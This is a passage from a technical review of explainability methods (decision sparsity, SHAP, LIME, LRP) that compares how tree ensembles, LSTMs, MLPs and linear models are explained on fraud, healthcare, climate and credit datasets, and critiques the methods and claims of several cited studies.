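- SEV⁻ is the smallest number of columns that must change from the row's values to the reference's values to make the decision negative.

SEV can separate models that have the same attributions, such as the earlier "all" and "any" models. For a row of four ones and a reference of zeros, the "all" model has an SEV⁺ of 4 and an SEV⁻ of 1, because setting one feature to zero reverses the decision. The "any" model has an SEV⁺ of 1 and an SEV⁻ of 4.

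Sun and colleagues trained an MLP with two layers of 128 units and 200 boosted trees of depth three on public datasets, with ten random splits each. Accuracy was close in the two families. The average values on the test rows with a positive prediction were:

| Dataset | SEV⁺, MLP | SEV⁺, boosted trees | SEV⁻, MLP | SEV⁻, boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 2.97 | 2.66 | 1.21 | 1.21 |
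| COMPAS (reoffending) | 1.01 | 1.12 | 1.53 | 1.13 |
| MIMIC-III (deaths in hospital) | 4.27 | 5.26 | 1.21 | 1.19 |
| German Credit | 1.04 | 1.10 | 1.58 | 1.50 |
| FICO (credit risk) | 1.01 | 1.00 | 2.83 | 3.58 |

Neither family is consistently sparser. Boosted trees need fewer columns for SEV⁺ on Adult, while the MLP needs fewer for SEV⁺ on MIMIC-III and for SEV⁻ on FICO. Most other differences are within the variation between splits. So XGBoost's sparser Shapley values on Diamonds do not imply that tree ensembles need fewer columns to justify a decision.

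A low SEV does not require a sparse model either. On Adult, a logistic regression with an L1 penalty had 88% zero coefficients and an average SEV⁺ of 1.95. With an L2 penalty, almost no coefficients were zero and the average was 2.30. A logistic regression that Sun and colleagues trained to minimise SEV⁺ directly had no zero coefficients and an average of 1.00.

Attribution scores also do poorly at identifying the smallest set of columns that changes a decision when set to reference values. For the boosted trees on COMPAS, Sun and colleagues set columns to their reference values in order of SHAP or LIME score until the decision changed. On average, this took about half of the seven columns, while the smallest set had 1.13.

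SEV depends on the reference, though not on an explainer. The follow-up paper, *Improving Decision Sparsity* (Sun, Wang and Rudin, 2024), shows that SEV⁻ tends to be lower when the reference is farther from the row. It therefore proposes using one reference for each cluster of rows with a negative decision, and a version for single decision trees that uses every negative leaf as a reference. For one credit applicant in the FICO data, using the population mean as the reference gave an SEV of 3, and the tree version gave 1. The paper also proves that the tree version always gives 1 when the row's leaf shares a parent with another leaf. A comparison between model families has to use the same references for both, because the tree version is low largely by construction.

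On FICO, retraining with a penalty for high SEV⁻ lowered the average from 2.83 to 1.52 for the MLP and from 3.58 to 1.84 for the boosted trees, where only the weights of existing trees changed. Both drops are larger than the original gap of 0.75 between the two model families. Test accuracy on FICO fell from 72% to 67% for the MLP and from 73% to 69% for the trees, although Sun and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy across their experiments as negligible.

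## LSTMs compared with gradient-boosted trees

A boosted tree ensemble predicts from a single row, such as one card payment. An LSTM also reads the rows before it, so an explainer can score every column at every time step. In a table with 445 columns, one payment and the eight before it give 4,005 scores. To compare the LSTM with trees, the analyst has to reduce these to one score per column, and the method used affects how sparse the attribution looks.

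### Scores for columns and time steps

*TimeSHAP* (2020) adapts KernelSHAP to recurrent models and can score whole time steps as well as columns. Scoring time steps requires switching past events on and off in every combination, about a million for twenty payments. To reduce this number, the method splits the sequence into a recent part and an older part and computes the exact Shapley value of each, which takes only four values of $v$. If the older part hardly matters, the method treats its events as a single group. Grouping the oldest twelve of twenty payments leaves a few hundred combinations. It also shortens the list of scores from twenty to nine, which by itself lowers the maximum entropy.

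*Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Irregular Temporal Classification of Multidrug Resistance Acquisition* (2024) extends this approach to models that make a prediction for intensive-care patients at every time step. Each patient gets a matrix with one score per column and time step.

An analyst can turn such a matrix into one score per column by summing over time, or avoid it by holding the history fixed and explaining only the current row. Suppose a model reads two payments from the same card. Its output is the current amount minus the previous amount, plus the current distance from home, all in standardised units. The previous amount is 3, the current amount is 4, the current distance is 1, and the background is zero everywhere. The output is 2. Because the model is additive, the Shapley values are the terms of the sum:

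| Way of reporting | Amount | Distance | Share of amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score per cell | −3 and +4 | 0 and +1 | 88%, in two cells |
| Signed sum over time | +1 | +1 | 50% |
| Sum of absolute scores | 7 | 1 | 88% |
| History held fixed | +4 | +1 | 80% |

The signed scores add up to the change in output, but the two scores for the amount mostly cancel, so the attribution looks dense. Cancellation can also make an attribution look sparser if it removes the minor columns. Absolute scores do not cancel, but they no longer add up to the change in output.

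With the history held fixed, the scores add up to 5. They compare the current payment with a background payment that follows the same earlier payment and would give an output of −3. A column that affects the output only through past payments gets a score of zero, so holding the history fixed can hide some of the columns the model uses.

Tree ensembles get information about the past from columns that summarise it. If the table had a column for the change in amount, that column's attribution in a tree ensemble computing the same output would be +1, equal to the signed sum. When the analyst holds the LSTM's history fixed, the trees' explanation still includes these summary columns, so the two attributions cover different information.

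The number of inputs also affects normalised measures. An attribution spread evenly over 100 columns of the current row has a normalised entropy of 0.76 if the analyst counts 445 columns and 0.56 if they count all 4,005 cells.

### A fraud-detection study in two versions

Uddin (2026), in *When Does Shapley-Guided Ensembling Help?*, compared XGBoost with an LSTM on the IEEE-CIS data, a public set of 590,540 card payments, 3.5% of them fraudulent. The aim was to test an ensemble that weights the two models for each payment by how well their attributions agree. The study's two versions differ on whether the LSTM's attributions are stable.

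In the first version, from April 2026, Uddin explained XGBoost with TreeSHAP and the LSTM with DeepExplainer, the software implementation of DeepSHAP. To measure stability, Uddin drew 30 samples of 200 test payments, ranked the columns by importance in each sample, and computed Kendall's W. For $m$ rankings of $n$ columns,

$$W=\frac{12\sum_{j=1}^{n}(R_j-\bar R)^2}{m^2(n^3-n)}$$

where $R_j$ is the sum of column $j$'s ranks over all the rankings and $\bar R$ is the average of these sums. W is 1 if the rankings are identical and averages $1/m$ if they are unrelated.

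W was 0.496 for the LSTM, 0.509 for a Transformer and 0.991 for XGBoost. A graph network, which links related payments, had a W of 1.000, but its explainer ranked 64 internal signals instead of the table's columns. Uddin considered explanations with a W below 0.5 too unstable for the documentation that US bank regulators expect, and advised banks to rely more on the tree model's explanations.

This comparison had several weaknesses. According to the revision, the LSTM in the first version's ensemble evaluation received single payments without history. The first version attributes the low W to variation across the 431 raw columns, which suggests the rankings covered all of them. The order of hundreds of columns with tiny scores can easily change from sample to sample. DeepExplainer's and KernelSHAP's rankings for the LSTM had a correlation of only 0.489, so the choice of explainer made a large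 difference.

The first version's faithfulness results are hard to interpret. Uddin measured sufficiency as the AUC that remains when the model keeps only the top $k$ columns, and comprehensiveness as the drop in AUC when it loses them. Higher is better for both:

| Model | Measure | $k=5$ | $k=10$ | $k=15$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | Sufficiency | 0.495 | −0.001 | 0.650 |
| XGBoost | Sufficiency | 0.500 | 0.501 | 0.511 |
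| LSTM | Comprehensiveness | 0.553 | 0.067 | 0.133 |
| XGBoost | Comprehensiveness | 0.193 | 0.260 | 0.288 |

An AUC cannot be negative, so at least one entry is wrong or is not an AUC. Uddin cited the LSTM's sufficiency of 0.495 at $k=5$ as evidence of unfaithful attributions because it is near chance, but XGBoost's 0.500 is also at chance. The LSTM's comprehensiveness at $k=5$ is nearly three times XGBoost's.

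In the revision, Uddin withdrew all the ensemble results from the first version, which had used test payments to set parts of the ensemble. The first version had also split payments into training and test sets at random, so payments from the same card could appear in both. XGBoost's PR-AUC (the area under the precision-recall curve) was 0.854 when Uddin rebuilt that design and 0.510 when the payments were split by date, but the two test sets differ and the cause of the drop is uncertain.

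### Replacing the top ten columns

For the revision, Uddin trained on the first 60% of payments, tuned on the next 20% and tested on the last 20%. The models received the 431 raw columns and 14 new ones that summarise the card's earlier payments, such as the number made in the past 24 hours. The LSTM also received the card's eight previous payments. Uddin explained XGBoost with path-dependent TreeSHAP and the three neural networks with Expected Gradients, holding the card history or the linked payments fixed. All attributions were on the logit scale and covered the same 1,000 fraudulent and 1,000 legitimate test payments.

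To test faithfulness, Uddin replaced the top $k$ columns, or all the others, with values from random training payments. Uddin divided the changes in logit by the null difference, as Carton and colleagues did, but averaged over payments before dividing, and counted a change as positive if it moved the logit towards the background average. Uddin did not subtract sufficiency from 1, so lower is better. The results for fraudulent payments at $k=10$, with 95% intervals, were:

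| Model | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness minus that of ten random columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.561 (0.537 to 0.588) | 0.487 (0.471 to 0.503) | 0.538 (0.515 to 0.563) |
| LSTM | 0.383 (0.351 to 0.416) | 0.587 (0.557 to 0.621) | 0.358 (0.323 to 0.391) |
| Transformer | 0.402 (0.350 to 0.455) | 0.596 (0.553 to 0.638) | 0.378 (0.327 to 0.430) |
| Graph network | 0.362 (0.321 to 0.401) | 0.586 (0.549 to 0.628) | 0.340 (0.298 to 0.380) |

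XGBoost scored best on both measures, and its intervals do not overlap with those of any neural network. The neural networks' intervals all overlap with each other. For legitimate payments, XGBoost's comprehensiveness was 0.691 against the LSTM's 0.420, but their sufficiency was almost the same, at 0.520 and 0.515 respectively.

The random control shows that every explainer identified columns that matter to its model. Ten random columns have a comprehensiveness of 0.022 to 0.025 in all four models (the score minus the gain). This is close to 10/445, or 0.022, the share ten random columns would have in an additive model of any sparsity. The control therefore does not correct for how many columns a model uses, as in the earlier 445-column example.

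Sufficiency adds little independent evidence because, in an additive model, normalised comprehensiveness and sufficiency add up to 1, with each column's contribution counting towards one or the other. For fraudulent payments, the sum is 1.05 for XGBoost, 0.97 for the LSTM, 1.00 for the Transformer and 0.95 for the graph network, so a model with higher comprehensiveness was almost bound to have better sufficiency. Uddin did not report an entropy, a Gini index or the highest score that any ten columns could reach, so the gap could reflect a sparser model, a more accurate ranking or both.

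Path-dependent TreeSHAP can make a tree's scores look too concentrated, but that does not directly inflate these results, because the test uses only the ranking of the columns. TreeSHAP may even put XGBoost at a disadvantage, since the test replaces columns according to the marginal rule and path-dependent TreeSHAP uses a different one. Uddin would have had to use the same value function for both models to find out how much the explainers contribute to the gap.

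Uddin's tuning selected 673 trees of depth 8, with half of the columns available to each tree. Column sampling tends to spread credit among nearly identical columns, so XGBoost might have scored higher without it. As trained, its top ten columns account for only a little over half of the effect.

The intervals come from resampling cards and describe one trained model per family. Uddin called the differences between models descriptive only and did not run paired tests on them, although all four models explained the same payments. The results come from a single dataset, in which 97.9% of the test payments are from cards that also appear in the training data.

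The comparison provides little evidence about the effect of recurrence, because holding the history fixed leaves out whatever the LSTM learned from the order of payments, and because the history did not help it much. Reading eight earlier payments raised its PR-AUC by 0.017 over an LSTM that read none, a gain that was not significant after correction for multiple tests. In two of three further experiments on earlier periods, tuning selected an LSTM without any history.

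### Four sources of instability

Uddin measured stability separately for retraining, repeated runs of the explainer, resampled payments and input noise. For retraining, Uddin fitted each model with three random seeds on the same data. For input noise, Uddin added random changes of 1% of a standard deviation to 139 continuous columns and compared the top ten columns before and after. The overlap is the Jaccard index, the number of columns in both lists divided by the number in either.

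| Model | Retraining, W | Explainer runs, correlation | Resampled payments, W | Input noise, top-ten overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.907 | exact | 0.936 | 0.654 |
| LSTM | 0.951 | 0.990 | 0.986 | 0.997 |
| Transformer | 0.858 | 0.981 | 0.947 | 0.993 |
| Graph network | 0.826 | 0.986 | 0.953 | 0.992 |

The LSTM is the most stable model under retraining, contrary to what the first version's results suggested. W is easier to read as the average Spearman correlation between two rankings, which is

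$$\bar\rho=\frac{mW-1}{m-1}$$

For three seeds, this gives 0.93 for the LSTM, 0.86 for XGBoost, 0.79 for the Transformer and 0.74 for the graph network. Stability for individual payments follows the same order. When Uddin compared each payment's top 20 columns between the main seed and the two others, the average correlations were 0.965 and 0.972 for the LSTM and 0.929 and 0.932 for XGBoost. These tests changed only the random seed, so they do not measure how much explanations would change after retraining on newer payments.

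Uddin attributes the reversal between versions to the new explainer and the new definition of stability. The definition cannot be the whole reason, because the LSTM still has a higher W than XGBoost in the column for resampled payments, which uses nearly the same definition as the first version, with samples of 500 instead of 200. The revision also ranked only the 30 most important features, which removes the noise from features with tiny scores, and it changed the LSTM and its data. Any of these changes could have raised the LSTM's score from 0.496 to 0.986.

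Under input noise, the neural networks' top-ten lists barely changed, while XGBoost's list changed by about two columns (an overlap of 0.654). Uddin considers this consistent with the step-like output of trees. The change is a fault in the explanation only if the model's own computation stayed the same. If the noise sent a payment to different leaves, a faithful explanation should also have changed, and the overlap does not distinguish these cases.

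### Agreement between the two models' attributions

The first version found no significant correlation between the LSTM's and XGBoost's overall importance rankings (−0.145, interval −0.411 to 0.126). It compared only the columns in at least one model's top 30, which lowers the correlation because a column can be included when only one model ranks it high. In the revision, correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.50 to 0.96.

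The ensemble used this agreement for each payment. Its PR-AUC on test payments was 0.5045, compared with 0.5025 for XGBoost alone and 0.3529 for the LSTM. The 0.0020 difference from XGBoost was within the margin of error. In an exploratory analysis of the 2,880 payments where the two models made different decisions, XGBoost was more likely to be right when agreement was higher, although the original weighting rule gave the LSTM more weight as agreement rose. Agreement was also somewhat higher for the frauds each model caught than for those it missed.

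### Health records with known drivers

In *Explainability of Traditional and Deep Learning Models on Longitudinal Healthcare Records* (2022), Cheong, Meharizghi and colleagues generated medical histories in which they knew which events affected the outcome. Each history contained up to 30 events of 45 types. Ten types raised the risk strongly, ten raised it less, ten lowered it, and fifteen had no effect. In one dataset, risk depended only on the combination of events. In the other, recent events had more influence, so two harmful events followed by a protective one carried a lower risk than the same events in the opposite order.

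The LSTM read the events in sequence and had an attention mechanism. XGBoost received only a count of each event type, so it could not tell these two orders apart. Cheong and colleagues explained both models with SHAP and also explained the LSTM with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the prediction backwards through the network. They then measured the overlap between the top $N$ events in an explanation and the $N$ events that were known to matter:

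| Explanation | Order irrelevant | Order matters |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, SHAP | 0.79 | 0.723 |
| LSTM, SHAP | 0.993 | 0.805 |
| LSTM, LRP | 0.993 | 0.818 |
| LSTM, dot-product attention | 0.178 | 0.117 |
| LSTM, self-attention | 0.85 | 0.526 |

The study concludes that LSTMs with SHAP or LRP provide better explanations than XGBoost, but it scored the two models' explanations against different sets of correct events. For the LSTM, the correct set was the patient's own relevant events, at most three per sequence. For XGBoost, it was all 30 relevant event types, whether or not they had happened to the patient. A random ranking of the 45 event types would put 20 of the 30 relevant ones in the top 30 on average, an overlap of 0.67, so XGBoost's 0.723 is barely above chance. Even the worst possible ranking would score 0.5.

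This test mostly measures how XGBoost ranks events that never happened, and its scores for these events may well be tiny. A fair comparison would rank only the events in each patient's record for both models. The results do support using SHAP or LRP rather than attention weights to explain an LSTM, because those comparisons use the same model and the same answers.

On real data, the order reversed and XGBoost scored higher than the LSTM. Cheong and colleagues predicted *C. difficile* infection from US Medicare claims and compared the models' attributions with lists of risk factors from doctors and published sources. The average overlap with these lists was 0.45 for XGBoost with SHAP, 0.305 for the LSTM with SHAP and 0.264 for the LSTM with LRP. The two models were almost equally accurate, with AUCs of 0.918 and 0.923. Almost half of the roughly 1,000 event types were risk factors, so a random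 ranking would give XGBoost an overlap of nearly 0.5, and its higher score is not evidence of a better explanation.

Training settings also affected the overlap. On the synthetic data where order mattered, XGBoost's overlap peaked at 0.764 after 11 rounds of training and fell to 0.723 by round 19, when its AUC was highest. The LSTM showed a similar decline when its embedding layer and learning rate were slightly too large, but not at the settings Cheong and colleagues chose.

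### An emulator of climate scenarios

In *ML-IAM v1.0*, Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained XGBoost and an LSTM to imitate integrated assessment models, which project energy use and emissions under different policies. Both models received 42 scenario inputs, such as population, GDP and the carbon price, and predicted nine outputs up to the year 2100. Both were accurate, with an average $R^2$ of 0.975 for XGBoost and 0.971 for the LSTM, whereas the fraud study found a large accuracy gap.

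XGBoost took the current inputs and the two previous values of its output, while the LSTM took inputs from three consecutive time steps and no outputs. Shin and colleagues explained XGBoost with TreeSHAP and the LSTM with Expected Gradients, and summed the LSTM's scores over the three steps.

For CO₂ emissions, the previous emissions value ranked first in XGBoost, followed by the carbon price, population and GDP. In the LSTM, the carbon price ranked first, and GDP, population and the cost of solar panels were in the top eight. The carbon price was also the leading outside driver of coal and oil use in both models. For gas, nuclear energy, methane and nitrous oxide, the leading driver differed between models.

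Including a lagged output as a feature can make a tree's attribution look sparser, because that feature absorbs the effect of earlier inputs. Suppose emissions start at zero and fall by one unit in each step with a carbon price of 1, reaching −3 after three steps. A model that uses the previous emissions and the current price attributes −2 to the previous emissions and −1 to the price. A model that uses the prices from all three steps attributes −1 to each, for a total of −3. Both explanations are exact, and they differ because the models have different inputs.

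When XGBoost projects a whole scenario, it uses its own earlier predictions as lagged values, and those predictions already depend on the carbon price. Shin and colleagues instead computed the attributions using lagged values reported by the original models, so the attributions describe a single step and understate the carbon price's effect on the full projection.

The LSTM cannot take missing values as input, so Shin and colleagues filled them in and added a 0/1 column for each input to mark the gaps. Several of these columns ranked among the LSTM's most important features for CO₂, probably because the pattern of gaps indicates which assessment model produced the scenario. XGBoost handles missing values directly and has no such columns. Data preparation can therefore make the two models' attributions differ in both ranking and sparsity, even where their predictions are similar.

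## Do models that make the same predictions get the same explanations?

On most tabular datasets, many different models predict almost equally well. Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect in 2001. A Rashomon set contains every model whose error is within a chosen margin of the lowest error. Two models in the set may give a row the same label, but their explanations may attribute that label to different columns.

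Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, argues that model family causes the differences in explanation between models that make the same predictions. Thackshanaramana trained XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost, a random forest and logistic regression at default settings on 24 datasets with 4 to 856 columns, and kept only the test rows to which all five models gave the same label, about 68% of them. For each row, the paper measures how well each pair of models' explanations agree by the Spearman correlation between their SHAP scores. With ten pairs per row, 9,351 rows gave 93,510 comparisons.

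The average correlation was 0.676 between two tree models and 0.415 between a tree model and logistic regression. The gap was statistically significant in 23 of the 24 datasets. Of the pairs, 35.4% had a correlation below 0.5, which Thackshanaramana counts as substantial disagreement. Among the tree models, correlations were 0.71 to 0.73 between two boosted models and 0.59 to 0.61 between a boosted model and the random forest.

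These models predicted the same label but not necessarily the same probability. If one model gives an applicant a 51% chance of default and another gives 99%, their predictions still count as agreeing. Some of the disagreement between explanations may therefore come from quite different predicted probabilities.

### MLPs disagree with each other almost as much as with trees

A second test added MLPs and gave these averages:

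| Pair of models | Average correlation | Pairs below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear and linear | 0.827 | 6.7% |
| Tree and tree | 0.717 | 10.0% |
| MLP and MLP | 0.552 | 34.4% |
| Linear and tree | 0.525 | 40.1% |
| MLP and tree | 0.509 | 48.8% |
| Linear and MLP | 0.509 | 46.9% |

Agreement between two MLPs differs by only 0.043 from agreement between an MLP and a tree model. The gap should be much larger, in favor of the two MLPs, if model family were the main cause of disagreement. Thackshanaramana accepts that this result does not fit the argument neatly, and suspects that random starting weights and the order of the training data lead MLPs to different solutions.

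In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 MLPs on three tabular datasets. The MLPs in a pool differed only in their starting weights, only in the order of the training data, or only in dropout, which switches off random units during training. They then measured how many of the top columns the attributions shared for pairs of MLPs that had nearly equal accuracy and predicted the same class for a row. Different starting weights generally gave the lowest overlap under all four attribution methods. Varying all three together gave results close to those for starting weights alone.

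A rough calculation separates this noise from the effect of family. If each model's scores are a pattern typical of its family plus independent noise, the correlation between two families is lower than the correlation between their typical patterns. The standard correction divides it by the square root of the product of the two within-family correlations. For MLPs and trees this gives

$$\frac{0.509}{\sqrt{0.552\times0.717}}\approx0.81$$

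The same correction gives 0.75 between linear models and MLPs and 0.68 between linear models and trees. The correction is only approximate for averages of rank correlations, but it suggests that MLPs and trees differ less in their typical explanations than either differs from linear models. Much of the low agreement between MLPs and trees comes from the MLPs' instability.

### A control with nothing to vary

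In the experiment that Thackshanaramana considers central, every model had the same training and test rows on 20 datasets. The explanations of two XGBoost models with different random seeds had a correlation of exactly 1.000, compared with 0.369 for XGBoost and logistic regression. Thackshanaramana concludes that training variance explains none of the gap.

Changing the seed probably did not meaningfully change the models, so the control compared each model with a copy of itself. By default, XGBoost uses every row and column for each tree and drops no trees, so it draws no random samples. XGBoost's *Frequently Asked Questions* attributes the small remaining differences between runs to the order of floating-point sums and to multi-threading. Thackshanaramana used default settings in the main experiment and mentions no others for the control. Logistic regression with an L2 penalty has a single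 best solution, so a new seed does not change it either.

Retraining on different rows is a stricter test. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (Balfaqih and Arief, 2026) trained models on 47 columns to predict whether a shipment of medical supplies goes by air or by land and sea. A random forest and a boosted model were each retrained on 20 random splits of the data, and each model's overall importance rankings had an average correlation of 0.76 to 0.79 between splits. The fraud-detection XGBoost model described earlier, which did sample columns, also had a correlation below 1 between seeds. The within-family correlation for trees is therefore well below 1.000 when training involves randomness.

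The freight study used KernelSHAP for every model, so the attribution method did not differ between families. For logistic regression and two small MLPs, much of the attribution went to destination countries and product groups. For the two tree ensembles and an MLP with three layers of 64 units, it was concentrated on quantity, price, weight and value. This suggests that a network's capacity may matter as much as its family.

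### Ranks of columns that hardly matter

Spearman correlation gives the same weight to a swap near the bottom of the list as to one near the top. Suppose two models use the same three columns out of 20, in the same order, and their other 17 scores are close to zero and in unrelated orders. The average correlation is then

$$1-\frac{6}{20(20^2-1)}\cdot\frac{17(17^2-1)}{6}\approx0.39$$

This pair would count as a substantial disagreement even though the models agree on everything that matters. The effect grows with the number of unused columns. Thackshanaramana found that agreement between trees and linear models dropped to 0.287 on tables with more than 50 columns and attributed the drop to the larger number of possible interactions, but unused columns could produce the same drop.

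Balfaqih and Arief measured how stable column rankings were when models were retrained. Over all 47 columns, logistic regression was more stable than the tree ensembles, with a correlation of 0.917, but the tree ensembles were more stable for the top five columns. The overlap between two top-five lists, measured as the share of columns in either list that appear in both, was 0.80 for the boosted model, 0.76 for the forest and 0.38 for the baseline MLP. Between different models, the overlap averaged 0.44 and ranged from 0.11 to 1.00.

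In Thackshanaramana's study, 76.8% of all pairs differed in at least one of their top three columns, as did 87.6% of pairs of a tree and a linear model. A swap between near-equal third and fourth columns is enough to count as a difference, and only 8.0% of all pairs had no top-three column in common. The clearest disagreement was on the Adult dataset, where the task is to predict income. Marital status, relationship and occupation ranked highest for XGBoost, while years of education, sex and age ranked highest for logistic regression. The relationship column has values such as "husband" and "wife", so it carries much of the information in marital status and sex. The two models may be using some of the same information through different columns.

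A worked example on COMPAS, a dataset on reoffending, overstates how much explanations disagree. For one defendant, the published attribution shares for XGBoost are 38% for prior convictions, 24% for age, 18% for charge degree, 11% for juvenile felonies and 9% for sex. For logistic regression, they are 42% for age, 29% for prior convictions, 16% for sex, 8% for charge degree and 5% for race. Thackshanaramana reports a correlation of 0.30 between the two lists. If columns missing from a list are given a share of zero, the correlation over the six named columns is 0.66, which is too high to count as substantial disagreement, although the top column is still prior convictions for XGBoost and age for logistic regression.

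The explainer also contributed to the gap. Thackshanaramana explained the trees with TreeSHAP and logistic regression with KernelSHAP, which may apply different value functions. The output scales may also differ. In *Benchmarking Classical Machine Learning Models for Shading-Fault Detection in Rooftop Photovoltaic Systems* (2026), the SHAP software returned log-odds for logistic regression and XGBoost but probabilities for a random forest and an MLP. When Thackshanaramana used LIME for all models on five datasets, the gap between tree pairs and tree–linear pairs was 0.078 (0.658 against 0.580), compared with 0.261 under SHAP on 24 datasets. The choice of datasets may explain part of the reduction. LIME's linear approximation also makes a tree look more like a logistic regression.

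Sampling noise in the explainer probably accounts for little of this gap. In Thackshanaramana's check, the variance between KernelSHAP runs was 0.007, compared with 0.145 between models. However, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* that repeated SHAP runs on the same model and row can differ substantially at realistic computing budgets.

### A theorem about the gap

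Thackshanaramana also presents a theorem according to which the gap between trees and linear models remains however much data there is. It assumes that the true relation between the columns and the target, $f^*$, contains an interaction, meaning that the effect of one column depends on the value of another. The argument has four steps:

1. In a linear model, the Shapley value of column $j$ is $w_j(x_j-\mathbb{E}[X_j])$, whatever the values of the other columns.
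2. A tree model learns the interaction, so its Shapley value for one column depends on the value of another.
3. Two tree models that make the same predictions approach the same function as the data grows. Their Shapley values converge, and their rank correlation approaches 1.
4. Between a tree and a linear model, the interaction reverses the sign of some scores on a fixed share of rows, which keeps the rank correlation below 1.

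The first two steps are sound for the marginal rule and a linear model's raw score. If $f^*=x_1x_2$ and the columns are independent with means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, the exact score of $x_1$ is $\tfrac12(x_1-\mu_1)(x_2+\mu_2)$, which depends on $x_2$.

The proof of the third step uses the conditional value function and correctly notes that if two models give the same output on almost all rows, $v(S)$ is almost the same for every set of columns. But this argument doesn't require the models to be trees. The scores of a tree and a linear model with the same outputs would also converge, which contradicts the fourth step. The contradiction disappears only if "the same predictions" means the same labels, while the scores explain the numeric outputs that determine the labels. In that case, the third step needs both models to approach $f^*$ itself, which any sufficiently flexible model family can do.

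Rank correlation can also stay low while the scores converge. Scores of (0.001, 0.002) and (0.002, 0.001) are almost identical, but their rank correlation is −1. If several columns have no effect, their scores approach zero in every model, but their order can remain arbitrary however small the scores get.

The fourth step also has a gap, because changing a score's sign does not always change the ranking. If the scores are (0.1, 0.5) in one model and (−0.1, 0.5) in the other, the second column ranks above the first in both.

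The theorem has two exceptions. The gap is zero if $f^*$ has no interactions, or if the two families can approximate the same functions. The second exception covers trees and MLPs, because a large enough tree ensemble or MLP can approximate any reasonable function as closely as desired. There should therefore be no lasting gap between them, although Thackshanaramana extends the result to neural networks. Fixing the models' size could avoid this exception, because a model of fixed size can approximate only some functions. But then two tree models need not approach $f^*$ either, so the third step would no longer be justified.

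The first exception is false as stated, because an additive target can still produce a lasting gap if it is not linear. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, the target is $3x_1^2+x_2$, and the label is positive when the target exceeds its average of 1. With enough data, a tree ensemble approaches the target, so its scores for $x_1$ and $x_2$ approach $3x_1^2-1$ and $x_2$. The best linear model is $1+x_2$, because $x_1$ and $x_1^2$ are uncorrelated, so its scores are 0 and $x_2$.

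At $x_1=0.9$ and $x_2=0.5$, both models predict a positive label. The attribution scores for $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 1.43 and 0.5 in the tree, and 0 and 0.5 in the linear model, so $x_1$ ranks first in the tree and $x_2$ ranks first in the linear model. Across all rows where the labels agree, the two models rank the columns in opposite orders 52% of the time, and more data does not change this. The target has no interactions, and the rankings differ because the linear model cannot represent a curve.

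Correlation between columns does not imply an interaction, which is a property of the target. A credit score could add up separate effects of income and savings, with no interaction, even if the two were strongly correlated. Thackshanaramana nevertheless considers virtually every real table with correlated columns to meet the assumption of an interaction.

A purely linear target is a case where all families can learn the same function. Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, simulated 10,000 credit scores as a weighted sum of four independent columns and trained five accurate models. The average sizes of the SHAP scores were:

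| Column | True formula | Random forest | Support vector machine | MLP | Convolutional network | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inquiries | 37.5 | 35.8 | 35.6 | 36.5 | 37.8 | 41.8 |
| Credit history | 31.25 | 29.6 | 27.7 | 30.5 | 35.4 | 31.4 |
| Utilisation | 25 | 24 | 22.7 | 23.8 | 22.6 | 23.7 |
| Delinquencies | 24 | 22.4 | 22.9 | 23.4 | 25.4 | 22.1 |

Li presents the differences as evidence that equally accurate models give different explanations. All five models rank inquiries first and credit history second. The only difference in ranking is that two of the models swap utilisation and delinquencies, whose true values are 25 and 24. The forest and the MLP give the same ranking, with attributions of similar size. With four columns, one such swap lowers the rank correlation from 1 to 0.8.

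The families can also agree on real data. In *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025), logistic regression and XGBoost ranked the same six columns highest, though two adjacent pairs were swapped. These were overall rankings, so the rankings for individual applicants may still differ.

### Tests within sets of near-equally accurate models

Brunet, Anderson and Zemel (2022), in *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions*, measured how often an applicant's explanation would change if a lender or insurer switched to an equally good model. For each of three risk datasets, they trained 100 networks with identical settings and different seeds, then separately selected the best 36 of 1,224 logistic regressions, MLPs and residual networks with varying settings and training rows. They used the same random samples to compute every model's Shapley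 values, so two models with identical outputs everywhere would have had identical explanations.

The table gives the probability that two models from the same set disagree for a given person. Two top-three lists count as different if they differ in any column or in the sign of any score.

| Dataset | Top three differ, seeds only | Top three differ, best 36 | Sign reversed in top five, seeds only | Sign reversed in top five, best 36 |
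|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCI Credit Card | 51.1% | 79.4% | 9.3% | 54.9% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 35.6% | 59.9% | 10.4% | 29.0% |
| Safe Driver (insurance) | 43.4% | 76.6% | 0.6% | 23.6% |

A new seed alone changed the top three features for a third to a half of the people. Wider changes to the model raised that share, and raised the rate of contradictory signs much more. Brunet and colleagues explain that models with the same prediction can have different explanations because a prediction depends on the model's value at one point, while an explanation depends on the model's shape around that point. On two of the datasets, they found almost no correlation between how much the models' predictions for a person varied and how much their explanations did. They also showed that correlated columns make reversed signs more likely in linear models.

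None of these sets contains trees, while those in *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (June 2026) contain only trees. That study started with 85 models from six families, including MLPs, and kept those with a squared error within 15% of the best. This left 16 boosted models on California Housing, and 16 forests and 11 boosted models on Wine Quality. No MLP was accurate enough to be kept, so the tests do not compare explanations of trees with those of neural networks.

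LIME scored slightly higher than SHAP on the study's rank-correlation measure of faithfulness, which shifts one column at a time. LIME scored 0.711 and SHAP 0.626 on California Housing, and they scored 0.313 and 0.290 on Wine Quality. Because the Wine Quality scores are low, a difference between two models' feature rankings on that dataset may come from errors in either ranking.

A further test covered the pairs of models whose top columns differed, 10% to 12% of pairs under SHAP. If the difference is real, each model should respond more strongly to its own top column than the other model does. This did not hold in 76% of cases on California Housing and 66% on Wine Quality, close to the result for random attributions. The study suggests that such differences often come from the explainer. However, shifting a single column is a narrow check, because a Shapley value also includes the column's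 effect in combination with others.

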